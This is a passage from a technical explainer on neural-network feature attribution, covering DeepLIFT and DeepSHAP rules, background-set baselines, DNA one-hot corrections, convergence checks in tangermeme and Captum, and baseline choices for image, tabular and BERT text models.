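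| Upward push first | ReLU(1) − ReLU(0) = 1 | ReLU(−2) − ReLU(1) = −1 |
| Downward push first | ReLU(−2) − ReLU(−3) = 0 | ReLU(−3) − ReLU(0) = 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The network subtracts the ReLU from x₁, so the first feature gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the second gets 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 |
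| DeepLIFT with Rescale | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The choice of rule matters here only because both features differ from the baseline. With the baseline (1, 0), only the second feature differs, and all four methods give it the full attribution of 1.

Shrikumar and colleagues found a similar problem with simulated DNA. They trained a network on sequences of 200 bases, with one output that should be high only if a sequence contained binding patterns for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. Integrated Gradients and Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 pattern a score of zero or less, even though the model needed both patterns. Using RevealCancel in the network's last, fully connected layer fixed this. All these methods used the same baseline, so switching rules alone can change which DNA bases an analyst highlights.

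RevealCancel isn't always better than Rescale. Using it in every layer of the DNA network gave noisier scores than using Rescale in the earlier, convolutional layers. Neurons in those layers detect patterns, and one that stays off may have received only noise. Rescale passes nothing back through such a neuron, while RevealCancel can still give credit to inputs whose effects cancelled out. On handwritten digits, however, replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the scores worse at identifying which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another.

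Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide credit in short stories. In one story, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and together they received $5 because the best score was 5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would give all $5 to the top scorer. The most common answer among 52 participants agreed with the Shapley values much better than with DeepLIFT's scores. This is some evidence that Shapley values match how people share credit, but people dividing prize money may use ideas of fairness that don't apply to pixels or DNA bases.

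### From one baseline to a background set

Lundberg and Lee's original DeepSHAP used a single baseline, the average input, and used the model's output on it to approximate the model's average output. Computing the average output directly takes many runs of the model, so they assumed that the features are independent and the model is linear. A linear model's output on the average input equals its average output, so one run is enough.

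"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" proposed computing the multipliers from the Shapley values of each small component of the network. This let DeepSHAP handle operations such as taking a maximum, for which DeepLIFT had no good rule.

Neural networks aren't linear, so the average input can be the wrong baseline. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, corrected this by computing scores for each baseline separately and then averaging them. The saturated function shows why the order matters. Keep the input at 2 and use the two baselines −1 and 3:

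| Baseline | Output on the baseline | Attribution to x |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two rows above | 0 | 1 |
| 1, the average of the two baselines | 1 | 0 |

Averaging the scores for the two baselines gives 1, but averaging the baselines first and then computing the score gives 0. The results differ because the function's output on the average baseline is 1, while its average output on the two baselines is 0. The function has only one feature, so the difference can't come from how a method divides credit between features.

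Chen and colleagues' theorem covers any number of features. Write φᵢ(x, x′) for the exact Shapley value of feature i with the single baseline x′, and D for the background set. The Shapley value for the whole set is then

φᵢ(x, D) = (1/|D|) × Σ φᵢ(x, x′), summed over every baseline x′ in D

When a feature is missing, it takes its value from a baseline, and the model's output is averaged over all the baselines in the set. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of these averages. Since the order of averaging and summing doesn't affect the result, the Shapley value for the whole set equals the average of the Shapley values computed for each baseline separately.

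The averaged scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baselines. In the example, that is 1 − 0 = 1. The original shortcut still works for linear models.

In the theorem, missing features take their values from a baseline, whether or not those values fit with the features that are present. If the input is a 74-year-old and a baseline is a child, some combinations could pair an age of 74 with a child's height. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using averages that account for such relationships, then simplified the calculation by assuming that features are independent. The theorem applies to this simplified version.

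### What remains approximate

The theorem is about averaging exact Shapley values, but DeepSHAP usually averages DeepLIFT's approximations to them.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Averaging exact Shapley values over single baselines gives the exact Shapley value for the background set | Proved |
| DeepSHAP's scores add up to the output minus the average baseline output | Proved, if the rule for every layer preserves that layer's sum |
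| DeepSHAP's scores equal the Shapley values | True for linear networks, but only approximate in general |
| Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores | Not guaranteed |

In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explain that the approximation comes from grouping features. For a neuron applied to a weighted sum, Rescale puts all the features in one group, computes the group's Shapley value exactly, and divides it among the features in proportion to how much each one changes the sum from its baseline value. RevealCancel does the same with two groups, one for features that raise the sum and one for features that lower it. More groups would bring the scores closer to Shapley values, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of groups.

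Even RevealCancel can therefore be wrong for a single neuron. For example, the output of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 2 at the input (1, 2). Both features increase the sum inside the ReLU, so both rules divide the 2 in proportion to 1 and 2, giving 0.67 and 1.33, but the Shapley values are 0.5 and 1.5. Repeating the calculation with more baselines does not correct the error for this one.

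Chen and colleagues (2019) measured such errors for ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100) on 100 random inputs, with a baseline of zeros. A variant of RevealCancel came much closer to the exact Shapley values than Rescale, and slightly closer than the original RevealCancel.

For larger models, exact Shapley values take too long to compute, so researchers rely on indirect tests. In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested DeepSHAP on a model that recognizes handwritten zeros. The model passes a neural network's output to a set of decision trees. They replaced the highest-scored tenth of the pixels with average values and measured the change in output. DeepSHAP did better than two popular alternatives, KernelSHAP and LIME, and about as well as IME, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. It was also about ten times faster. The test shows that DeepSHAP can find influential pixels, but it doesn't measure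 how close the individual scores are to the Shapley values.

The researchers recommend DeepSHAP for debugging models and finding scientific leads. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest either running a method with stronger guarantees until it finishes or using a model simple enough to interpret directly.

Speed is the main reason to accept the approximation. With 20 baselines and 50 points per path, Integrated Gradients needs 1,000 gradient evaluations, while DeepSHAP needs the equivalent of 20 backward passes, plus the forward passes. This makes it practical to use a background set instead of one baseline, which can help when, for example, a black baseline hides the importance of dark pixels.

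### The correction for one-hot encoding

DNA needs an extra step because changing one base alters two of the four numbers at that position. If the baseline has G and the input has A, the number for A rises from 0 to 1 and the number for G falls from 1 to 0. A score based only on A would leave out the effect of losing G.

The correction subtracts the multiplier of the baseline's base from the multiplier of each possible base. Here is an example with invented multipliers:

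| Base | Multiplier | Input minus baseline | Contribution | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (in the input) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| G (in the baseline) | −0.1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The position's true contribution is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, which is also the corrected score for A. An analyst who wants only the score for the base in the input can skip the correction and add the four contributions. The SHAP software library's notebook *DeepExplainer Genomics Example* does this and assigns the total to the base in the input. The same sum works for Integrated Gradients.

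The corrected scores for C, G and T are called hypothetical attributions. They estimate what each base would contribute if it replaced A in the input. However, the multipliers were computed with A in place, and replacing A could change them. To find the effect of a particular mutation, it is safer to mutate the input and rerun the model.

If the input and the baseline have the same DNA base at a position, the score there is exactly zero. *Tutorial A3* for tangermeme, a software library for DNA models, shows these zeros as gaps in a known binding pattern when the baseline is a single shuffled sequence. Averaging over more shuffles fills in the gaps, because different shuffles match the input at different positions.

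With several baselines, the software must apply the correction for each baseline before averaging, because the multipliers and the base to subtract both depend on the baseline. The correction can't be computed from the average multipliers alone.

### Checking the sum in software

Unlike Integrated Gradients, DeepSHAP doesn't approximate an integral, so adding steps can't reduce a large convergence delta. If every layer follows a suitable rule, the delta should be no larger than rounding error. A larger delta suggests a mistake in the calculation.

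tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* demonstrates this with BPNet, a network that reads 2,114 DNA bases and predicts where the protein GATA2 will bind. One output predicts the total amount of binding, and another predicts its profile across 1,000 positions. The example places the binding pattern AGATAAG in a random sequence and uses 20 dinucleotide shuffles as baselines:

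| Calculation | Convergence deltas |
|---|---|
| Total binding, in tangermeme | 0 to 0.00000018 |
| Total binding, in Captum with the one-hot correction | −2.27 to −3.78 |
| Binding profile, with one nonlinear layer unregistered | 0.66 to 1.40 |
| Binding profile, after registering that layer | Below 0.000001 |

The large Captum deltas came from how the sum was checked, not from errors in the attributions. Captum applied the one-hot correction before checking the sum, so the sum included hypothetical scores for bases that weren't in the sequence. In the small example above, this would mean adding all four corrected scores and getting 1.0 instead of 0.6. Captum's attributions matched tangermeme's, and without the correction its deltas were also around 10⁻⁷.

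Recomputing the deltas from Captum's results didn't help, because Captum had already averaged over the baselines. The example avoids this problem by passing 20 copies of the same baseline, so averaging changes nothing. An analyst can check one baseline at a time the same way.

The deltas of 0.66 to 1.40 come from a real error in how both libraries handled a custom layer. The example reduces the profile to one number by multiplying each position's logit by its probability and adding up the results, and the custom layer does the multiplication. Each library keeps a list of nonlinear operations and treats everything else as linear. The custom layer wasn't on either list, so both libraries passed ordinary gradients through it. tangermeme warned about the large deltas, but Captum did not.

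The mistake is easy to miss in a plot of the scores. When the sequence contained AGATAAG, the faulty scores highlighted the same pattern as the correct ones, only with taller letters. When it contained GATAA, a weaker version of the pattern, the faulty scores still highlighted it, but the scores computed with the layer on the list did not. The model's predicted profile for that sequence had no clear peak, so the faulty scores suggested binding that the model barely predicted.

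To fix the error, the developer had to put the multiplication in one layer and the addition in another, because the rule for nonlinear layers requires an output of the same size as the input. tangermeme lets users add the new layer through an option. In Captum, the only way the developer found to add it was to edit a list inside the library's code.

A tiny delta still doesn't prove that the right logits got the credit. Each probability in the profile depends on all 1,000 logits, but the rule gives the whole change in each product to the logit at the same position. The sum would be correct even if another logit had caused most of that change.

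Rounding errors are usually easy to distinguish from errors caused by missing rules because they are much smaller. On the total-binding output, the deltas were around 10⁻⁷ on a CPU and between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ on a GPU. Using more digits of precision reduced them to below 10⁻¹⁵ on both. When *Tutorial A3* turned off the rule for ReLU in another DNA model, the deltas rose to between 1.8 and 12.1.

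tangermeme's *deep_lift_shap*, the manual page for the function, gives a default warning threshold of 0.001. A fixed threshold can mislead if the outputs are very small, so the delta should also be small compared with the predictions. When the cause is unclear, an analyst can rerun a few examples on an ordinary processor with higher precision. A rounding error will shrink, but an error from a missing rule will remain. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, must also be off during the calculation.

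SHAP also checks the sum, but its genomics notebook turns this check off with `check_additivity=False`. Anyone who copies that code should turn the check back on or compute the gap separately.

### Attention, normalization and recurrent layers

The DeepLIFT rules above cover weighted sums and operations with one input. Many newer networks contain layers that fit neither description:

| Layer | What it does | Consequence for DeepLIFT |
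|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization during prediction | Scales and shifts each value by fixed amounts | The Linear rule works |
| Layer normalization | Divides values by a measure of their own spread | Each output depends on all the inputs, so Rescale doesn't directly apply |
| Attention | Multiplies values by weights that also depend on the input | Needs a rule for products and one for the weights |
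| LSTM | Multiplies signals by gates that open and close | Needs a rule for products |
| Max pooling | Keeps the largest of several values | Needs a rule for maximums |

If a library treats such a layer as linear, the scores can add up to the wrong total, as they do for a product. In the earlier example of a review with "not" and "good", the model's output is x₁ × x₂, and both gradients at the input (1, 1) are 1. With the baseline (0, 0), the library gives each word a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 although the output rose by only 1. Ancona and colleagues used a similar product to show that Rescale can violate completeness, while Integrated Gradients satisfies it.

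A better rule for a product sets each factor's multiplier to the average of the other factor's baseline and input values. This gives each word (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, which is its Shapley value. The rule preserves the sum for any product of two numbers, but a library has to apply it at every multiplication in the network.

According to *Tutorial A3*, tangermeme doesn't support every activation function or pooling layer, and it treats any layer missing from its list as linear. Both tangermeme and Captum attach their rules to named layers. If a developer writes the multiplication in an attention layer directly into the model's code, there may be no separate layer to attach a rule to, in which case the developer would need to rewrite that part of the model first.

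The original DeepLIFT software is no easier to use with new models. Its developers tested it with old versions of Keras (2.2.4) and TensorFlow (1.14.0), according to its Ecosyste.ms catalog entry, *DeepLIFT*. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues listed how to apply DeepLIFT to recurrent networks as an open question.

DeepSHAP can still produce useful rankings for some recurrent models. In 2019, Chen and colleagues applied it with Rescale to an LSTM that passed its output to a set of decision trees. When they hid all 60 features and restored them in order of their scores, the model's performance recovered slightly faster with DeepSHAP's ranking than with those from two sampling methods. But this test depends only on the order of the scores, so anyone interpreting their sizes still needs to check the sum.

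For a model with any of these layers, it makes sense to compute the delta for a few pairs of inputs and baselines before looking at any attribution maps. If the delta is large and the analyst can't add the missing rule, Integrated Gradients is a good alternative because it needs only ordinary gradients.

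## How a change of baseline changes the highlighted features

Changing the baseline can move the highlights to other parts of the input in four main ways, which the small models below show one at a time. Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP with the Rescale rule give identical scores in all these examples, so the changes come from the baseline alone.

### Features that match the baseline

A feature that equals its baseline value scores zero, as in the earlier day-or-night example. A night detector with only two pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, shows how the blind spot moves with the baseline:

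f(p₁, p₂) = 2 − p₁ − p₂

Darker pixels give a higher output. The input has one black pixel and one gray pixel, (0, 0.5), so the output is 1.5.

| Baseline | Output on the baseline | Black pixel | Gray pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gray (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The black pixel gets no credit with a black baseline, and the gray pixel gets none with a gray baseline.

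Feature values close to the baseline also tend to get small scores. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified three-variable model of air movement, and uses the system's average state as the baseline. All three variables show little importance around the center of the system's range, as we would expect for inputs close to the baseline.

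### Changes in sign and ranking

Suppose a sentiment model adds up a score for each token, with 1 for "fine" and 0 for "plot". The output for "fine plot" is 1. The analyst builds the baseline by replacing both words with the same token:

| Model's score for the baseline token | Output on the baseline | "fine" | "plot" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
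| 1.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |

If the baseline token is worth 1.5, "plot" gets the stronger highlight even though the model treats it as neutral. "Fine" counts as evidence against a positive review because it is less positive than the token it replaced. The two words get equally strong highlights when the baseline token is worth 0.5, and "plot" gets the stronger one at any higher value.

"Fine" scores exactly one point higher than "plot" in every row, so the ranking changes only if we ignore the signs. Many saliency maps show only the size of each score. The signed order can also change if the baseline uses different tokens in different positions. If a token worth 1 replaces "fine" and a token worth −1 replaces "plot", "fine" scores 0 and "plot" scores 1.

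### Features that must occur together

Now take a DNA model that responds only to G followed by A:

f = ReLU(m₁ + m₂ − 1)

Here m₁ is 1 if the first base is G and 0 otherwise, and m₂ is 1 if the second base is A and 0 otherwise. The input is GA, so the output is 1.

| Baseline | Output on the baseline | G | A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros (no bases) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| GC | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
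| TA | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GA and AG, averaged | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With an all-zeros baseline, the value inside the ReLU rises from −1 to 1. The output stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises steadily, so the average gradient is 0.5 for each base. The Rescale rule gives the same number by dividing the change in output, 1, by the change inside the ReLU, 2.

With GC as the baseline, A gets all the credit, as "good" did when the baseline already contained "not". An analyst who tried only this baseline might conclude that the model ignores G. Averaging the scores from the GC and TA baselines gives each base 0.5, which is one reason to use several baselines.

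Averaging over baselines can also make a pattern look weaker than it is. GA and AG are the only two ways to order these letters, so an analyst who shuffles the input to make baselines will sometimes get the input back. Both bases score zero when GA is compared with itself, which halves the average scores. An average baseline output of 0.5 instead of 0 suggests that this has happened.

### Features that can replace each other

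Other models need only one of two features. Shrikumar and colleagues used a function like this one to show how gradients fail:

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − m₁ − m₂)

Let m₁ and m₂ mark two copies of a pattern. The output is 1 if the sequence contains at least one copy and 0 if it contains neither. The input contains both. This table compares it with the previous model, which needs both features:

| Baseline | Scores if the model needs both | Scores if the model needs only one |
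|---|---|---|
| Neither present | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| First present | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Second present | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

When the baseline already contains one copy of the pattern, the model outputs 1 for both the baseline and the input, so there is no difference to divide among the features. This is correct, since adding a second copy doesn't change the output. But a reader who sees only the scores could think that the model doesn't use the pattern at all.

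The same thing can happen with a background set. If 90 of 100 baselines contain one copy and the other 10 contain neither, each copy gets an average score of only 0.05.

The top row also shows why one baseline may not be enough. The two models work in opposite ways, but their scores are identical when the baseline contains neither feature. An analyst has to try a baseline that contains one of the features to tell the models apart.

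### Evidence from photographs

The best-known demonstrations of these effects use image classifiers. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the black parts of a killer whale get no highlight when the baseline is a black image. Changing the baseline to another plain color moves the blind spot to that color. Sturmfels and colleagues then consider four baselines that aren't a single color:

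| Baseline | How to make it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | Move every pixel as far as possible from its actual value | It contains a lot of information about the photograph, so it doesn't represent missing information |
| Blur | Blur the photograph | Smooth areas barely change, so edges and fine texture get more of the credit |
| Uniform noise | Give every pixel a random value | Some pixels match the photograph by chance |
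| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the photograph | Some pixels barely change |

Averaging over many random baselines reduces the effect of chance matches between input and baseline pixels. The baselines can also be real photographs from the training data. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) uses this approach in expected gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from a distribution, and argues that this avoids forcing any particular pixel value to be unimportant.

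A varied background set doesn't guarantee that every important pixel will show up. In the night detector above, suppose half the baselines are black and half are white. The black pixel's average score is 0.5, but the gray pixel's scores of −0.5 and 0.5 cancel out. In a linear model, a pixel always scores zero if it equals the average of the baselines, so with this set gray pixels score zero instead of black ones. Deep networks aren't linear, so the scores needn't cancel so exactly.

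To compare the baselines, Sturmfels and colleagues removed the top-scored pixels from 1,000 correctly classified photographs and measured how far the logit fell. Training photographs and uniform noise did better than most alternatives. The blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that baselines score better on this test when they resemble the replacement pixels. In another test, they removed a box around the center of each saliency map. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores, perhaps because the main object is usually in the middle of the photograph.

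"Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines" doesn't name a best baseline, and it warns against picking the one with the most natural-looking maps. In one of its examples, a model classifies handwritten digits using a corner patch whose brightness reveals the answer. A simple edge detector produces a more sensible-looking map by outlining the digit, but expected gradients correctly highlights the patch.

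More recent results also show large effects. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* compares three methods on 500 photographs, using a benchmark score called DiffID on which higher is better. GIG and SIG are versions of Integrated Gradients that follow different paths from the baseline to the input:

| Method | Zeros | Average color | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
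| GIG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| SIG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Each method does best with a different baseline. SIG, the paper's own method, leads Integrated Gradients by 0.189 with a baseline of zeros but by only 0.010 with a blurred baseline. Most of SIG's apparent advantage therefore comes from using a baseline that suits Integrated Gradients poorly. The scoring test also uses a baseline, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves for a linear model that changing the test's baseline can change which method scores best.

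### One black image or 1,000 photographs

Chen and colleagues used DeepSHAP to test how the baseline affects the attribution given to dark pixels. They applied it to a small image classifier with 75.56% accuracy and explained its predictions for photographs of a black plane, a black horse and a black ostrich. Dark pixels got little of the total attribution when the baseline was a single black image, even though there were many of them, but got a large share when the baselines were 1,000 random training images. They found the same pattern with Integrated Gradients and with IME.

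They describe the results from the black baseline as biased. They are right that this baseline can't show whether a black pixel matters, but that follows from the formula and holds for any model. It is harder to say whether the second set of scores is accurate. Black is at one end of the brightness scale, so black pixels differ a lot from most training images, and this alone can raise their scores. The experiment also covers only three photographs, chosen because they show black objects, and the maps don't show whether a score is positive or negative.

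### The same image in different numbers

Keeping the baseline at zero can cause the same problem with images as it did with Fahrenheit and Celsius. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network to read handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. They made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so black became −1 and white became 0, and adjusted the constants in its first layer to cancel the shift. The two networks have the same weights and make the same predictions, with 98.3% accuracy.

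A one-pixel version shows the effect on attributions. The first network computes 2x, and the second computes 2(x + 1). A dark gray pixel is 0.25 in the first encoding and −0.75 in the second, so both networks output 0.5.

| Baseline | Score in the first network | Score in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| The number 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Black | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Kindermans and colleagues compared two networks whose inputs encode pixels differently, so that zero is black for the first and white for the second. Integrated Gradients gave different maps for the two networks with a baseline of zeros and identical maps with a black baseline, which Kindermans and colleagues defined as the lowest pixel value in the data.

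*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* shows that the black baseline can fail too. One experiment added a checkerboard to every image, instead of subtracting the same number from every pixel, and again adjusted the network to cancel the change. The checkerboard appeared in the saliency maps. When the experiment was repeated with a faint drawing of a cat, Integrated Gradients showed the cat in its explanation for a digit, with both black and zero baselines.

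The cat appears because the network expects it in every image. To this network, a plain black image looks like an image with the cat subtracted, so the attributions include the effect of putting the cat back. The solution is to add the cat to the baseline as well. For any shift m,

(x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′

The differences and the values inside the network are then the same as before, so both methods return their original scores. In practice, this means applying every data preparation step to both the baseline and the input. Kindermans and colleagues point out that a cat in a saliency map is easy to notice, but a similar mistake in an audio or language model might not be.

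### The baseline as a source of error

Some researchers see this sensitivity to the baseline as a flaw to fix. If the explanation changes when the model and the input haven't, it seems to reflect the method more than the model. The shifted digits support this view, because people who change how a computer stores an image don't intend to change the explanation.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) makes a strong case for seeking one right baseline for medical images. When a doctor wants to know which parts of a scan led a model to predict a disease, the ideal baseline is the same patient's scan without the disease. It differs from the input only in the diseased areas, so Integrated Gradients gives zero to everything else. A black image also differs from the scan in healthy areas, which can then receive misleading scores. The paper proves that,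 under certain conditions on the model, a baseline close to the ideal one gives attributions close to the ideal ones. The proof allows larger errors for more distant baselines but doesn't show that they will occur.

Nobody has the ideal baseline scan, so the analyst has to generate an approximation. A map that highlights only the disease doesn't prove that the model uses nothing else. If the model also used a hospital's stamp in the corner, the stamp would get a score of zero because it appears in both scans. To check for such a shortcut, the analyst would need a baseline without the stamp.

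Researchers disagree on how to remove the error. *FRInGe* describes several attempts to make the choice of baseline less arbitrary by averaging over baselines, building sets of them or giving some more weight than others. In one particle physics study, averaging over ordinary background events gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zeros.

By contrast, *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) defends the all-black image. It argues that people and models both read an image from its pixel values, which start at zero, just as people judge a car's speed against things that stand still. But it also shows that an object detector outputs boxes and class scores for a black image, so black isn't a neutral input for the model. The shifted digits are another problem for the argument, since zero can also mean white.

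### The baseline as a question

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, say that whoever wants the explanation should choose the baselines deliberately. On this view, changing the baseline changes the scores because it changes the question being answered. If grading software gives an essay a B+, for example, the student probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−, so the essays that did get an A− are better baselines than the full set of essays.

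Merrick and Taly applied the idea to a model that predicts whether a borrower will default on a loan. It gave a high-income applicant a score of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. They computed Shapley values with two background sets:

| | All applicants | Accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Average output on the baselines | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
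| Debt compared with income | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The columns add up to the differences in output, apart from rounding. The applicant's debt, credit score and income seem irrelevant when the applicant is compared with everyone, but all three counted against the applicant in the comparison with people who got loans. The second comparison is more useful to someone who wants to know why the lender said no.

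Chen and colleagues explained a model's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years. With 1,000 people from the general population as baselines, age and sex were very important. With 1,000 men over 60 as baselines, sex had no effect because every baseline was also male, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more. Neither result is wrong, but the second is probably more helpful because a health researcher would rarely compare a 74-year-old man with the whole population.

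Changing the baseline can also change the sign of a feature's score. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) gives a two-feature example in which one feature seems to protect a person from rejection when the baselines come from the whole training set. When the baselines are similar people whom the model accepted, the same feature becomes the main reason for the rejection. Both can be true if the person does better on that feature than most people but worse than similar people who were accepted.

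Some baselines can produce comparisons that aren't useful. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction about a person's income using baselines with random values for every feature. Capital gains (profits from selling investments) got a score of −0.79, far larger in magnitude than any other feature's. The person had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the data, but almost all the random baselines did, so the score mostly reflects a comparison with very unusual people. With baselines from the real data, the score was −0.03.

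A large background set also averages many separate comparisons, which can hide important features. For a prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour, the hour of the day had an average score of only 3 rentals, compared with 47 for the temperature. Yet the hour had the largest score of any feature in over 60% of the individual comparisons. Its positive and negative scores had mostly cancelled out in the average. Merrick and Taly therefore recommend looking at how the scores vary across baselines before relying on the average.

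The average output can also be an odd point of comparison. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* points out that there may be no possible input that produces it. For instance, if a model outputs only 0 or 1, its average might be 0.5, and the method then explains why the output was 1 rather than 0.5, a value the model never gives.

Whether a change in the scores is an error depends on what the analyst meant by each baseline. Using the general population as a baseline makes a different comparison from using older men, so we should expect different scores. But if an analyst uses a black image and random noise as two ways to represent "no information", and the two baselines highlight different pixels, at least one of them represents it poorly. Writing the question as "Why this output instead of that one?" before computing scores makes it easier to tell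 these situations apart.

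## Choosing a baseline for text classifiers

A text classifier assigns a text to a class, such as "positive" or "negative". Many developers start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or from its relatives DistilBERT and RoBERTa. BERT first learned general language patterns by predicting words hidden behind a mask token. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on labeled examples of their own task. A token may therefore appear in the original training but not in fine-tuning.

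Sometimes a text has a natural alternative to compare it with, such as the same sentence with "like" in place of "dislike". More often, the analyst wants to compare the text with no text at all, and has to choose something to stand in for each missing word.

### Five stand-ins for a missing word

| Baseline | What it stands for | Did the model meet it in training? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
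| Zero embedding | A word with no content | No | Zero may mean something to the model |
| Padding token | Empty space after a short text | Yes, but the software normally hides it | The model has to read a token it usually ignores |
| Mask token | A hidden word to guess | Yes, but usually not in fine-tuning | The model never saw a text made only of masks |
| Unknown token | A word outside the vocabulary | Rarely, in BERT | It suggests a strange word, not a missing one |
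| Average embedding | A blend of every token in the vocabulary | No | No real token has this embedding |

The zero embedding was the original recommendation for text. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, objected that this choice assumes the zero vector carries no information. They instead trained a replacement vector, together with a small network that masks as many tokens as it can without changing the model's output much.

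BERT also complicates the use of a zero baseline, because at each position it adds token, position and segment embeddings and then normalizes the total. If the analyst sets only the token embedding to zero, the other two remain. Shrinking the whole total towards zero doesn't solve the problem, because normalization undoes the shrinking. For example, (0.2, −0.5, 0.3) and (0.02, −0.05, 0.03) become practically the same vector once BERT divides each by its own spread. The model then receives nearly the same input along most of the path, and almost all the change in output happens right next to the baseline, where evenly spaced steps can miss it. A large convergence delta would be a warning sign that they have.

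Zeroing an embedding doesn't remove the token's position. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) uses the zero vector to mask embeddings for a classifier that averages its outputs over all positions. Because masking the embeddings alone wasn't enough, the method also masks those outputs.

Captum's *IMDB TorchText Interpret* calls padding one of the most commonly used baselines for tokens. Software normally tells the model to ignore padding, but if it did so when computing attributions, the embeddings at those positions would have no effect on the output and would all get scores of zero. Seldon's and Captum's tutorials therefore have the model read the padding as if it were text. Enguehard argues that the padding embedding is untrained, so it could lie close to some words and far from others. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, suggest that training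 may have changed it. In either case, training didn't teach the model to treat it as the absence of a word.

Captum's default baseline of 0 can also be confusing, because its meaning depends on the model and the input. For BERT, it is in effect the padding token, according to a comment on GitHub, because padding is token number 0 in its vocabulary. In RoBERTa, token number 0 marks the start of a text, so the same default would fill the baseline with start markers. If the analyst passes in embeddings instead of token numbers, 0 means the zero vector.

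The mask token is a more plausible way to represent a missing word, because BERT learned to predict the words it replaces. Enguehard argues that this should leave its embedding about as close to one word as to any other. But BERT was trained on masks scattered among real words rather than on fully masked text, and ordinary classifiers aren't fine-tuned on masks at all. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) addresses the second problem by including masked texts in fine-tuning. Some generative models, such as Steerling-8B in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, avoid it because they train on masks throughout.

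Unknown tokens are more common in the input of older models that store whole words. BERT splits most rare words into pieces in its vocabulary, so it seldom uses the unknown token. LIME is a method that blanks out random sets of words and fits a simple model to the results. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* nevertheless found that, with 3,000 sets per text, LIME did better with the unknown token than with the mask in seven of nine tests on BERT. The paper suggests this is because fine-tuning had trained the unknown token but not the mask. It didn't compare the two for Integrated Gradients on BERT, so we don't know whether the unknown token is also better there.

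Unlike a zero vector, an average embedding has a typical size. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) replaced some tokens while training generative language models and found that zero vectors often caused infinite gradients, while the average embedding didn't. Although this result is about training, it suggests that zero can be a problematic input. However, the average counts a rare word piece as much as "the". Using it is also different from averaging attributions over sampled texts.

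### Why the special tokens stay

Every BERT input starts with a token called CLS and ends with one called SEP, with another SEP between two texts such as a question and a passage. Many classifiers use the output at the CLS position to make their prediction. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) notes that both tokens are always present and never masked in training. In layers 6 to 10, over half of BERT's attention goes to SEP, although changing that attention barely affects the output. The paper speculates that parts of the network attend to SEP when their usual function doesn't apply to the input. A baseline without these tokens would be a strange input for reasons unrelated to the missing words.

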